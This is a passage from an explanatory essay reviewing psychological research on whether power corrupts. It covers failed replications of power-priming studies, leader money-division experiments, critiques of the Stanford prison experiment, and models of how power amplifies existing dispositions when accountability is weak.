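A closer parallel comes from golf, where Burgmer and Englich reported that the recall task made people much better at putting (*d* = 0.71). In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the putting experiment twice and also tried computer tasks. Across 603 people, the effect on motor skill was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

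Their first experiment also revealed a problem with the essays. Outside readers rated the narrators' power at 5.43 out of 8 in the high-power group and 1.25 in the control group. But when participants rated how much in charge they had felt in the situation they described, the averages were 3.53 and 3.27 out of 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The control group had written about an ordinary conversation from the day before, and many of them had apparently felt in charge then too. Researchers who read the essays may therefore think the task made one group feel more powerful, even though both groups reported feeling about equally in charge.

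In 2011 the Dutch social psychologist Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data, and journals went on to retract more than fifty of his papers. He had co-written several papers on power with Joris Lammers, including *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* (2009) and *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010), on whether powerful people judge others more strictly than themselves. His co-authorship does not show that he invented the data in these two papers, and other researchers have continued to treat them as genuine. Khademi and colleagues, for example, cited the hypocrisy paper in 2021 as evidence that power can lead to immoral behaviour. Stapel did not co-write the papers on the letter E, responses to suffering or motor resonance, so excluding his work would not change this section's evidence about empathy.

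### Replies from the defenders

Lammers, Galinsky and two colleagues have suggested why priming sometimes fails. People who struggle to remember having power may conclude that they are not very powerful, so the recall task could have no effect on them or even backfire. The researchers tested this in four online experiments. In one, 100 people did the recall task and then rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Among those who had found remembering easy, the high-power group was 1.34 points more accepting on a seven-point scale. Among those who had found it hard, the high-power group was 0.70 points less accepting, though this reversal could be due to chance.

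The researchers had only measured how easy people found it to remember, and those who found it easy to remember having power might have been people who often have it in real life and differ in other ways too. In the last experiment, with 202 people, they varied the difficulty by asking for either two memories or eight. With two, the high-power group felt more confident than the low-power group, by 5.26 to 4.09 out of 7. With eight, the averages were 4.76 and 4.62. Lammers and colleagues add that writing about power eight times ought to make the aim of the study more obvious, so a demand effect should have widened the gap between the groups, but the gap shrank. This is a good reply to the claim that priming works only because people guess the aim, although people tired of the task may also be less inclined to help the researcher.

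Ease of recall is a less convincing explanation of Many Labs 3. None of the four experiments tested perspective-taking. If half of the participants in Many Labs 3 found remembering easy, and the high-power essay worsened their perspective-taking by a *d* of 0.5, the essay would have had to improve it by about 0.44 in the other half to produce the overall effect of 0.03. That would be a strong reversal, and Lammers and colleagues did not find reliable reversals. Their participants also found the ordinary recall task easy on the whole, rating it above 5 out of 7.

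In two of the four experiments, including the one about speeding, power had no statistically significant effect across all participants. If that is typical, the recall task has a small average effect on a mixed group of people, as its critics say.

A second dispute concerns a 2009 paper by Lammers, Stapel and Janka Stoker. It distinguished social power (influence over others) from personal power (freedom from others' influence). In an experiment with 113 people, the two had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on how readily people pursued rewards. Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated the experiment with 295 people. Those who recalled social power stereotyped less than those who recalled personal power, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the effects were much smaller than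 in the original. Neither kind of power affected the pursuit of rewards.

The original researchers disagreed, arguing in an invited reply, *Social and Personal Power*, that the new results largely support their own. Social and personal power again had different effects on stereotyping and similar effects on the pursuit of rewards. They attribute the weaker effect on stereotyping to an unreliable measure, and they argue that a change in the instructions explains why neither kind of power affected the pursuit of rewards compared with the control group.

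The point about stereotyping is reasonable, because an unreliable measure does shrink effects. The point about rewards fails because two kinds of essay that do nothing will also produce similar results. The similarity supports the theory only if both groups differ from the control group. Neither side's reading helps the corruption account much, since both sides agree that remembering power over other people led to less stereotyping than remembering independence from them. A boss may need to notice how people differ in order to manage them, while someone who can ignore others has no such need.

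### Power can also make people more perceptive

Some experiments found the opposite of what the letter-E experiment seemed to show. In *Give a Person Power and He or She Will Show Interpersonal Sensitivity* (2009), Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall reported four studies of how accurately people judge others. They gave participants powerful or powerless roles in one study and used priming, including the recall task, in others. The high-power groups were more accurate than the low-power groups. This seemed to be partly because they felt respected and proud, and people who feel secure may have more attention to spare.

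These results don't necessarily contradict the 2006 paper. Someone who reads faces well may still forget that a friend hasn't heard about a bad dinner. The effect of power may also depend on whether a person was already inclined to care about others. But the criticisms of small samples and priming apply to these results too, so anyone who doubts that writing an essay can make students self-centred should also doubt that it can make them perceptive.

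Researchers still use the recall task. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, Guo and Yun (2026) gave it to 146 undergraduates in China. Those who had written about having power rated their current sensitivity to others' emotions at 4.14 out of 7, compared with 5.33 among those who had written about someone having power over them. The effect size (*d* = 1.45) was nearly twice that of the original effect on perspective-taking.

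The students then took an Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort words when violent words share a key with unpleasant words versus pleasant ones. Both groups strongly associated violence with unpleasantness, but the association was somewhat weaker in the high-power group (*d* = 1.21). Guo and Yun conclude that feeling powerful reduced the students' empathy, which made their automatic reactions to violence less negative.

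The essays' effect on how powerful the students felt seems too small to explain most of their effect on empathy. They changed felt power by a *d* of only 0.55. Even if felt power perfectly predicted empathy among students who wrote the same kind of essay, it would account for a change in empathy of only 0.55. Empathy changed by more than twice that, and imprecise questionnaires cannot explain a gap that large, so most of the effect must have come from something else. Writing 200 words about being controlled by another person might stir up emotions whether or not it makes the writer feel weak. The students also rated how powerful they felt immediately before rating their empathy, and Khademi and colleagues found that participants were most likely to guess the aim under this arrangement. There was no neutral group, so we can't tell whether remembering power reduced empathy or remembering powerlessness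 increased it.

### What a failed priming experiment can show about real power

Many Labs 3 is good evidence that writing briefly about power does not make students worse at judging what an absent friend knows. If the essays did make them feel powerful, it is also evidence against any theory in which a passing feeling of power is enough to make people self-centred. Participants in the preliminary test by Khademi and colleagues said they felt powerful, but they may have said so because it was the obvious answer after writing about power. Power may still make people bolder, as the 2025 meta-analysis found, without affecting their ability to take another person's perspective.

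The failed replication in Many Labs 3 shows much less about people who hold power for years. A chief executive's staff may laugh at bad jokes, hide bad news and stop disagreeing, and the chief executive may eventually lose touch with what other people think. Students writing an essay for an experiment don't go through this. But the successful experiments were just as far removed from real power. If writing an essay is too different from running a company for the Many Labs 3 result to count, then the letter E result doesn't count either, and neither provides evidence that running a company harms empathy.

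Failures to replicate the recall task also count against some theories more than others. Magee and Smith attribute the effects of power to not needing other people, and writing an essay doesn't change whether participants need anyone. Kipnis attributed them to giving orders, which nobody does in the recall task. To test either theory, researchers have to put participants in charge of people who really depend on them.

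## Experiments that give people real power over others

Some researchers have let participants decide what happens to other people, usually how much money those people take home, and recorded what the participants did. Unlike writing an essay about having power, these decisions can leave someone else worse off. In an early experiment of this kind, David Kipnis (1972) tested whether supervisors treat workers differently when they can reward and punish them.

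### Supervisors with and without formal powers

In Kipnis's experiment, 28 business students each managed workers in a simulated company from another room. Half of the students had formal power to raise or cut a worker's pay, transfer the worker or fire them. The other half could only try to persuade workers to do better. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis sent both groups the same production figures, so neither group had more reason than the other to think badly of its staff.

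MacLellan (2013) summarises Kipnis's results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. Students with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers, and only 32 (16%) relied on persuasion alone. They also rated the workers' ability and value to the company lower than students without formal powers did. Students without formal powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' efforts to the workers' own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 35% of the students with formal powers said yes, compared with 79% of those without. The two groups did not differ in self-esteem.

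The first result is not very surprising, because students who had only persuasion had to use it every time. The students' opinions of the workers are more interesting, and fit Kipnis's theory that people who use threats and rewards take the credit for the work. But each group had only 14 students. The percentages for the coffee invitation correspond to 11 students in one group and 5 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 76 percentage points.

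MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment, wrote to journal editors and specialists, and found none. In MacLellan's own attempt, only seven supervisors took part, e-mailing two fictional workers about a sudoku puzzle. The four supervisors with formal powers made only one threat of punishment, and MacLellan suggested that managers had become less willing to use such powers since 1972. However, all four offered their workers a $2 raise, and Kipnis had counted raises as a formal power. Three of the seven supervisors openly doubted that the workers existed. Kipnis's findings therefore still rest on his own study of 28 students.

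### Dividing money with followers

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, gave students power over real people's earnings. In the first of two experiments, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and made 162 of them leaders at random. Each leader privately chose how to pay themselves and their followers, who were sitting in the same room and had no say. The options were as follows, with 100 points worth $5.60:

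| Option | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Under both selfish options, the followers lost six points in total for every five the leader gained, compared with the default. The instructions did not label any option as selfish.

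The researchers varied power by giving leaders either one follower or three, and by letting only some leaders choose the very selfish option. Each leader saw one version of the game and did not know that others existed, which made it hard to guess the study's aim and behave accordingly.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, later ran the same game with 149 leaders at another European university. The table gives the percentage of leaders who chose either selfish option. The figures for the first experiment are estimates from a statistical model, and those for the second come from a simple count.

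| Experiment and options | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Bendahan and colleagues, three options | 39% | 61% |
| Bendahan and colleagues, four options | 59% | 78% |
| Giurge and colleagues, three options | 24% | 26% |
| Giurge and colleagues, four options | 53% | 47% |

In the Swiss experiment, having more followers and having more options each raised the share of selfish leaders by about 20 percentage points. In the later experiment, only the extra option made a difference. Across both sets of options, leaders with three followers were 3 percentage points less likely to be selfish than leaders with one (95% confidence interval about −19 to 13). An effect of followers as large as the Swiss one therefore looks unlikely in the later experiment.

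One possible reason is that Giurge and colleagues asked leaders to answer a questionnaire about moral dilemmas before choosing, which may have made them more scrupulous. The effect of the extra option is also less certain than it appears in the table. It was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues added back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity.

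### Leaders who broke their own rule

In their second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues asked 270 students what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, which gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70. Another 16% chose an equal split of 90 each, and only 3% chose the selfish option, which gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. The researchers announced these results to everyone before the game began.

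The game had three stages of five rounds each. In the first stage, all 168 leaders in the final sample had one follower and the three options from the poll. Nothing changed for 96 of them in the later stages. The other 72, picked at random, gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage, they also gained a fourth option, which paid the leader 250 points and each follower 10. Leaders earned $59 on average, so they had more at stake than participants in most such experiments.

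| Estimated probability | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power: selfish in all five rounds | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders who gained power: selfish in no round | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Other leaders: selfish in all five rounds | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Other leaders: selfish in no round | 50% | 51% | 49% |

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among these leaders, 81% of those who gained extra power still chose a selfish option at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53% of those who gained none. So a private chance to take someone else's money was enough for more than half of the leaders without extra power to break their own rule.

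The gap between 81% and 53% probably exaggerates the effect of power, because the leaders who later gained power were already somewhat more selfish in the first stage. They did not yet know they would gain it, so this difference must have arisen by chance in the random draw. The change between stages is better evidence because it accounts for each group's starting point. Selfishness rose among the leaders who gained power and stayed flat among the others.

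Most of the rise came in the third stage, when the more lucrative option appeared. The smaller rise in the second stage, when leaders had gained only followers, could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06). There was also no sign that repeating the decision was enough to make leaders more selfish, since those whose power stayed the same were about as selfish in the last five rounds as in the first five.

### Why random assignment matters here

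A survey of real managers could not rule out that greedy people had sought the bigger jobs or that scrupulous people had left them. Neither explanation applies to the Swiss leaders, who were given power at random. The two groups in the second experiment also held similar views before they played. Excluding the few who recommended the selfish option, 88% of those who would gain power and 84% of the others recommended the default. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the corruption account than any comparison of leaders with followers, however large, but they support only its claims about behavior.

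### Worse people or better opportunities?

Bendahan and colleagues think that breaking a social norm has a psychological cost and that power lowers this cost. They express a leader's satisfaction as

*U* = *L* + *lx* − λ(*p*) × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far the leader favours themselves, *l* is the gain from each unit of *x*, and *n* is the most that other people would accept. The term λ(*p*) is the discomfort that a leader with power *p* feels for each unit beyond *n*. If λ(*p*) is greater than *l*, the leader stops at *n*. If it is smaller, the leader takes as much as possible. Power corrupts in this model because λ falls as *p* rises.

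The researchers observed only leaders' choices, however, and did not measure λ. Leaders could make the same choices without any change in how they feel about fairness. For example, a leader who dislikes being ahead might value each option at their own pay minus half the gap between it and the average follower's pay. In the first experiment, an equal split is worth 210 to this leader. With one follower, the selfish option is worth 270 − 0.5 × 140 = 200, so the leader splits equally. With three followers, it is worth 270 − 0.5 × 100 = 220, so the leader takes it. The total harm is the same, but each follower loses less, so the leader feels less bad about taking the money.

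Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened, but reply that it also happens outside the laboratory, where an official who steals public money takes very little from each taxpayer. That is a good defence of the experiment's realism. It also means that the extra followers may have changed only the leaders' situation.

The fourth option raises a similar problem, because someone who would break a rule for 150 points but not for 50 looks principled when offered only 50. Adding a fourth option could also have made the third look moderate. This does not seem to be the main explanation, because many leaders in the experiment by Giurge and colleagues chose the very selfish option itself.

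Bendahan and colleagues suggest a way to test whether power changes how leaders behave even when their opportunities stay the same. A leader would keep the same options towards one follower throughout, while the researchers added other followers and options. If the leader then started to treat the first follower worse, a better opportunity could not be the reason. Researchers could also take the extra power away and see whether leaders went back to their earlier choices.

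Giurge and colleagues came closest to such a test by asking leaders about moral dilemmas unrelated to the game, such as whether a doctor should give a patient in pain an overdose of painkillers. Leaders who knew they would control three followers' pay gave less weight to principles of justice and the common good than leaders with one follower (a difference of a little under half a standard deviation). This suggests that power can affect people's judgment on matters they have no power over. But leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger groups, which may have affected their answers, and they were no more selfish when they divided the money.

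### Testosterone and honesty

Power increased selfish choices most among leaders with high testosterone, which Bendahan and colleagues had measured in saliva about three weeks before the game. Gaining power increased the growth in selfish choices more than twice as much for leaders one standard deviation above the average testosterone level as for those one standard deviation below it (1.91 versus 0.81 on the scale of the statistical model).

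The evidence for testosterone's role is weaker than the evidence for the effect of power itself, because nobody assigned testosterone at random. Men in the study had more than five times as much testosterone as women, so comparing high and low levels largely means comparing men with women. Bendahan and colleagues controlled for sex and found no reliable difference between the patterns for men and women, but 168 leaders are too few to separate the influence of testosterone from that of sex well.

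Mead and colleagues (2018) looked for an effect on dark traits themselves and found that gaining power raised scores on the exploitative and entitled part of narcissism among people with high baseline testosterone. A rise in these scores is closer to a change in character than a selfish choice in a money game is, but it may reflect only how people felt while they were in charge.

Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire made fewer selfish choices in the first stage, but gaining power made them more selfish too. Bendahan and colleagues conclude that honesty did not protect leaders from this effect, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that each standard deviation of honesty reduced it by up to about 30%.

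### The Stanford prison experiment

In the best-known study of people who suddenly gain power, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 young men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a Stanford basement in 1971. Guards forced prisoners to do push-ups, refused to let them use the toilet and made them sleep on concrete. Zimbardo had planned to run the study for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He argued that the role of guard had been enough to make normal students cruel.

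Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi argued in 1975 that the students had not really been consumed by their roles and might have been acting as they thought guards and prisoners should (The Stanford Daily, *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment*). Few people paid attention until Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, went through the archives and interviewed 15 participants. He found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners.

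Recordings support this. Prison Legal News quotes Zimbardo's assistant David Jaffe telling a guard that "every guard is going to be what we call a 'tough guard'". Researchers who studied the tapes write in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* that people did not become cruel of their own accord simply because they were given the role of guard.

Because the guards were coached, the study provides almost no evidence that power corrupts. They had both power and encouragement to be harsh, and Zimbardo didn't run a second prison with uncoached guards for comparison. Some of the cruelty may have come from the role, but it could equally have come from a wish to help the researchers.

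Zimbardo's results may also have depended on who volunteered. Carnahan and McFarland (2007) placed two newspaper advertisements for volunteers. One described "a psychological study of prison life", as Zimbardo's had, and the other was the same but omitted "of prison life". Students who answered the prison advertisement scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance, and lower on empathy and altruism, than those who answered the other.

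This is the selection account applied to an experiment's volunteers. Random assignment made Zimbardo's guards similar to his prisoners, but both groups could still differ from young men in general. Carnahan and McFarland did not test Zimbardo's volunteers, so they could show only that an advertisement like his attracts such people. Their result would help explain why the guards were so willing to be harsh, but not why guards and prisoners behaved differently.

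A second mock prison turned out differently. In a study that the BBC filmed and broadcast in 2002, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alex Haslam divided 15 men into guards and prisoners and did not tell the guards to be tough. The guards were uneasy about their authority and never became a united group. The prisoners did unite, and they overthrew the guards. Everyone then tried to live as a commune, but the commune soon began to fail, and some of the men proposed a much harsher regime. Reicher and Haslam ended the study early.

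The BBC study shows that people given a guard's power do not always become cruel. It provides little evidence of how often they do, because it followed a single group of men who knew they would be on television. The result is also less encouraging than it may seem, because some of the men wanted a harsher regime to bring order to a group that had stopped functioning.

### Does power make people less helpful?

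Power might also make people less inclined to help. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 effects from 48 Chinese and English works, with 14,871 participants in total. In each experiment, researchers made some people feel powerful and others powerless, then measured helping, donating, cooperating or a similar behaviour. The average effect was −0.08 on a scale almost identical to *d*, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.11.

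On average, power did not reliably make people more or less helpful. At the lower end of the interval, about 60% of powerless participants would be more helpful than the average powerful one, so a large average decline is unlikely. The average was almost the same, at −0.10, for the 29 effects from experiments that gave people control over resources or put them in a role. Most of the experiments instead used recall or imagination, which might be expected to have a weaker effect than real control over other people.

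This result and those of the Swiss experiments can both be true, because a leader may take more from followers when given the chance and still be as willing as anyone to help a stranger. Wei and Jiao's meta-analysis also found that power was linked to harmful behaviour but hardly at all to helping.

The effects also varied widely around the average. Based on Zhu and colleagues' estimates, 80% of the true effects lie between about −0.9 and 0.8, so power made people much less generous in some experiments and much more generous in others. This seems to depend partly on whether anyone was watching. Power increased generosity when other people could see it (0.75, with an interval from 0.32 to 1.17). When nobody could, power appeared to reduce it (−0.37, from −0.76 to 0.02), although this could be due to chance. In one experiment Zhu and colleagues describe, powerful participants gave more than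 powerless ones when the charity would name its donors, and less when it would not. Power also increased helpfulness when researchers pointed out what the helper stood to gain.

If this pattern is right, powerful people help partly for the sake of their reputation, and their public generosity is a poor guide to how they behave in private. But the evidence is limited, because only ten effects concern visible behaviour. Four of these seem to come from two experiments that were each counted twice, since a thesis and an article report groups of the same size with the same share of women. These four include the three largest of the ten.

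The published table of effects also contains errors. More than a dozen rows pair a negative effect with an interval that is entirely positive. Where the article describes these experiments in its text, the negative effect is correct, so the errors are probably in the intervals. Even if all these effects were positive, a simple average would rise by only about 0.2, and power would still have little overall effect on helpfulness.

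### Power and status

Power often comes with status, meaning respect and admiration, and the two may have different effects. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) reported experiments with 824 people in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*. People in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help at the expense of their own reputation. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people in low-power roles.

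The researchers then asked 150 people how much power and status they had and let them divide money anonymously. Those who reported more power gave more, and those who reported more status gave less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status took longer to speak up for a good cause.

A plausible explanation is that people with status depend on others' good opinion and so have more to lose by doing something unpopular, while people with power can risk it. The experiments with assigned roles are the best evidence for this. In the other two studies nobody assigned power or status, so generous people may simply have felt more powerful. The finding about anonymous giving is also hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' result that power, if anything, makes people less generous when nobody is watching. The title's claim only compares power with status, so it could be true even if power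 had no effect and status made people worse.

Power without status may be especially dangerous. Adam Galinsky, Nathanael Fast and Nir Halevy argue that low status feels threatening and that power frees people to act on that feeling. Galinsky told the Kellogg School of Management (2011) that this combination can lead people to belittle those under their authority. Prison guards fit the description well, because they control nearly everything in prisoners' lives but often get little respect, and a minor official who can hold up someone's visa might fit it too. On this view, people who gain respect along with power should behave better than those who gain power alone.

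Dependence can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment with 199 people, *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) found that holding power made people feel more grateful, and more grateful people were more willing to return a favour. Leaders who see their position as a gift may treat others better than leaders who think they earned it, though the experiment did not test this.

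### Short sessions, small stakes and students

The leaders in the money games were business students with an average age of about 21. MacLellan cites research in which business and economics students cooperated less than nurses, so these leaders may have been more selfish than most people from the start. Random assignment still makes the comparison between stronger and weaker leaders fair, but it cannot show that power would have the same effect on nurses, or on fifty-year-olds who spent decades working their way up.

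The first Swiss experiment took about 15 minutes. Leaders gained $2.80 by choosing the selfish option over the default, and $8.40 by choosing the very selfish one. The followers lost part of an unexpected payment from a university, not their wages. A minister who can award a contract worth millions faces a far stronger temptation but also risks prison, so it is hard to say whether small stakes make the effect of power look larger or smaller than it is.

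The game also left out much of what usually comes with power. Leaders were anonymous, and their followers could not complain, resign, vote them out, flatter them or hide bad news from them. Bendahan and colleagues suggest adding a chance of getting caught, which would make the game more like most offices. Without that risk, the leaders' position resembled that of a ruler who answers to nobody, except that their power lasted only for the session.

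Neither team followed up with its leaders after the experiments ended. Bendahan and colleagues also did not measure narcissism, Machiavellianism or psychopathy, so their experiments cannot show whether the leaders who took the most had darker personalities beforehand, or whether anyone's personality became darker during them.

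## When power brings out existing dispositions

By the end of the second Swiss experiment, some leaders who had gained power chose a selfish option in every round and others never did, although all had the same number of followers and the same options. The amplification account attributes such differences to what people were like before they had power. Michelle Obama gave a popular version of this account in a 2012 speech: "Being president doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are" (quoted in Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self*, 2017).

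### An equation for amplification

Suppose researchers could score the harm that each person does to others in a year, *H*. Let *P* be 1 for people with power and 0 for everyone else, and let *D* be 1 for people who already had dark traits and 0 for the rest. Then

*H* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*P* + *b*₂*D* + *b*₃*PD*

Here *b*₀ is the harm an ordinary person does without power, and *b*₂ is the extra harm a dark person does without power. The effect of power on the harm ordinary people do is *b*₁, which should be above zero if power corrupts people in general. The interaction, *b*₃, is how much larger that effect is for dark people, and amplification requires it to be above zero.

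In an invented example, *b*₀ is 10, *b*₁ is 0, *b*₂ is 2 and *b*₃ is 18:

| | Harm without power | Harm with power | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| People with dark traits | 12 | 30 | +18 |

If people with dark personalities make up a share *s* of a group, giving everyone in it power raises average harm by *b*₁ + *b*₃*s*. The rise is 1.8 if they are 10% of the group and 9 if they are half of it. If harm scores have a standard deviation of 9, a researcher who tested the first group would report a *d* of 0.2 and might call the effect of power small, even though *d* would be 2 among the people with dark personalities in that group.

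The average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If power slightly reduced the harm done by everyone else (a *b*₁ of −2), average harm in the first group would fall by 0.2, even though harm by its dark members had risen by 16. An average effect near zero, like the one Zhu and colleagues found for helpfulness, therefore doesn't show that power leaves individuals unchanged.

Selection makes amplification matter more because it gives power to the people whom power changes most. In the invented town where applications and interviews raised the share of posts held by people with dark personalities from 5% to 19%, power-holders would do 3.7 points more harm on average than everyone else. The gap would be 0.9 points if a lottery had filled the posts, and 0.3 points if selection had worked as before but power had changed nobody. The 3.7-point gap is about three times the sum of these two.

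Interactions between power and disposition are hard to measure because researchers must compare two differences, each with its own error. With 200 people split evenly by power and by disposition, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect of power extends about 0.28 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, and the interval for the interaction extends about 0.55. If only 20 of the 200 have dark traits, the interval for the interaction extends about 0.92 on either side. Most laboratory studies are too small to detect anything but a very large interaction.

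### Tests on kind and selfish people

Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) compared communal people, who see themselves as helpful and sensitive to others' needs, with exchange-oriented people, who keep score in relationships. Participants divided tasks between themselves and a partner. According to Nautilus, feeling powerful instead of powerless led exchange-oriented participants to leave more work to their partner and communal participants to take on more themselves.

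In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) found a similar split by moral identity, which is how central being fair, kind and honest is to a person's self-image. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more in their own interest when they felt powerful. Feeling powerful also made them less likely to notice the moral side of a decision. Both effects were reversed in people with a strong moral identity. On this explanation, power changes what people notice as well as freeing them to do what they already wanted. This is closer to Guinote's theory that power narrows attention to a person's goals.

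The result for people with a strong moral identity doesn't fit easily with the Swiss money games, in which honest leaders also became more selfish when they gained power. But Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders new and more lucrative ways to take money, while the participants in the moral identity experiment only felt powerful. Feeling powerful may be less likely to override a person's principles than the temptation to take more money.

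Van Dijk and De Cremer (2006) tested leaders and followers who faced the same temptation. Dutch students in groups of four could each take tokens from a pool of 400, and the researchers doubled whatever was left and divided it equally. Each token left in the pool returned half a token to every student, so a student who took one gained half a token overall and the other three each lost half. According to Nautilus, competitive and individualistic students took more when the researchers had named them leader, and said they felt more entitled. Being named leader made no difference to cooperative students. This matches the invented example, where power makes some people worse and doesn't change the rest. But followers could take tokens too, so the experiment may show more about the effect of being called a leader than of having control over others.

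Kindness may also affect how well powerful people read others. *Social Power Facilitates the Effect of Prosocial Orientation on Empathic Accuracy* (Côté, Kraus et al., 2011) found that people more inclined to care about others judged others' emotions more accurately. In all three of its studies, this link was stronger among people with power. The first study treated power as a lasting feature of a person's outlook, the second induced both the feeling of power and concern for others, and the third tested employees in high or low positions in an organisation.

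Each of the three studies has a weakness that another partly makes up for. The employees had real power, but they did not receive it at random, and an organisation that promotes caring people only if they are also perceptive would produce the same pattern. Random assignment in the second study rules this out, but researchers induced the concern for others within an hour, so it was not a lasting disposition. The first study used the way heart rate varies with breathing as an indicator of concern, but Van Kleef and colleagues had treated the same measure as a sign that people were calming themselves down.

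### Tests on dark traits

Unlike these studies, a Dutch study of 225 managers (Wisse and Sleebos, 2016) measured a dark trait. Subordinates of the more Machiavellian managers reported more abuse, such as being ridiculed, and this link was stronger among managers who saw their position as powerful. Because subordinates rated the managers' conduct, the managers could not make themselves look better. But bullying a team into submission may make a manager feel powerful, so the abuse could have come before the sense of power.

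Much of the other evidence people offer for amplification includes no comparison group without power. Nautilus cites a German study in which 76 prisoners convicted of high-level white-collar crimes were more narcissistic than 150 managers, and a Dutch one in which subordinates rated 81 leaders and described the honest and humble ones as more ethical. These studies show that character matters among the powerful. It also matters among people without power, so to support amplification, a study has to show that character matters more among the powerful.

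Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, made that comparison with 206 people, using testosterone as the disposition. Participants arrived in groups, saw the room where they would supposedly work together, and then went to separate cubicles. The researchers told each participant that they had the best leadership score. Some were made the "Boss", who would instruct and evaluate the others and divide the group's earnings, while the rest were told that everyone would have equal control and an equal share. While waiting for a group task that never happened, participants answered a narcissism questionnaire according to how they felt at that moment. They also rated statements about misusing power, such as whether a boss may sometimes take credit for a subordinate's idea.

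The published coefficients imply these differences between bosses and other participants, in standard deviations. "High" and "low" testosterone mean one standard deviation above and below the average for the participant's sex.

| Outcome | High testosterone | Low testosterone | Gap between the two, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation and entitlement | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.50 (−0.08 to 1.07) |
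| Willingness to misuse power | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.60 (0.03 to 1.16) |

Becoming boss clearly raised entitlement among people with high testosterone and had no detectable effect among people with low testosterone. The last column shows the test of whether the effect differed with testosterone. For entitlement, the interval includes zero, so this result does not establish that testosterone made the difference. The evidence that it did so for willingness to misuse power is only slightly stronger. The bosses felt only a little more powerful than the others, at 63 out of 100 compared with 55, so real authority might have a larger effect.

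The University of Melbourne's headline, *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, goes well beyond the finding that power raised entitlement. The other three parts of narcissism that the researchers measured, superiority, self-admiration and leadership, did not reliably rise. Mead and colleagues had expected this, because they argue that power makes people feel they deserve special treatment, not that they are better than others. Even the rise in entitlement was a temporary state rather than a lasting change in personality.

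### How far to trust these tests

The experiments on scorekeepers and on moral identity manipulated power through priming, so the doubts about the recall task apply to both. The token game and the testosterone experiment assigned people roles instead, and the studies with real managers and employees had no random assignment. No one seems to have run a large direct replication of any of these interactions, like the Many Labs 3 replication of the sarcastic e-mail study.

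Researchers have reported that power affects people differently depending on whether they keep track of favors, how moral they consider themselves, how cooperative they are, how much testosterone they have, and whether they are European American or Asian American. This variety is another reason for caution, because someone who tests ten irrelevant traits has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant interaction by luck. But chance would make power appear to improve selfish people about as often as it appeared to make them worse, and the published results mostly show them getting worse. The results are less consistent on whether kind people improve.

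### Weak accountability

A simple model shows why dispositions matter more when nobody is checking. Suppose an official takes a bribe of *G* only if

*G* > *qF* + *m*

where *q* is the probability of getting caught, *F* is the penalty, and *m* is the amount of money it would take to overcome the official's scruples. One official has an *m* of $50,000 and another an *m* of $1,000. With a one in five chance of a $100,000 penalty, neither takes a $10,000 bribe, and nobody can tell which of them is honest. If the auditors leave, the second official takes it and the first still refuses. If the bribe then rises to $60,000, both take it.

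Zhu and colleagues found that power increased generosity only when other people could see it, which is consistent with this. *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review by Tobore (2023), discusses a harsher example, seemingly normal people who enslave and beat their maids. The victims are usually foreigners with no papers, or with papers tied to that employer, so they can hardly complain to anyone. Tobore concludes that anyone in the employer's position could easily become abusive where abuse has no consequences. Stories of abuse can't establish that, because employers who treat defenceless maids decently don't make the news. They do show that some people who behave acceptably in public behave very differently towards someone who cannot report them.

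Oversight may also require more than disapproval. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2012) found that people with more power and more self-focus were less affected by social influence when making ethical decisions. If so, colleagues' good example will have little influence on a self-centred minister, though corrupt colleagues will also find that minister harder to sway.

### Insecure bosses

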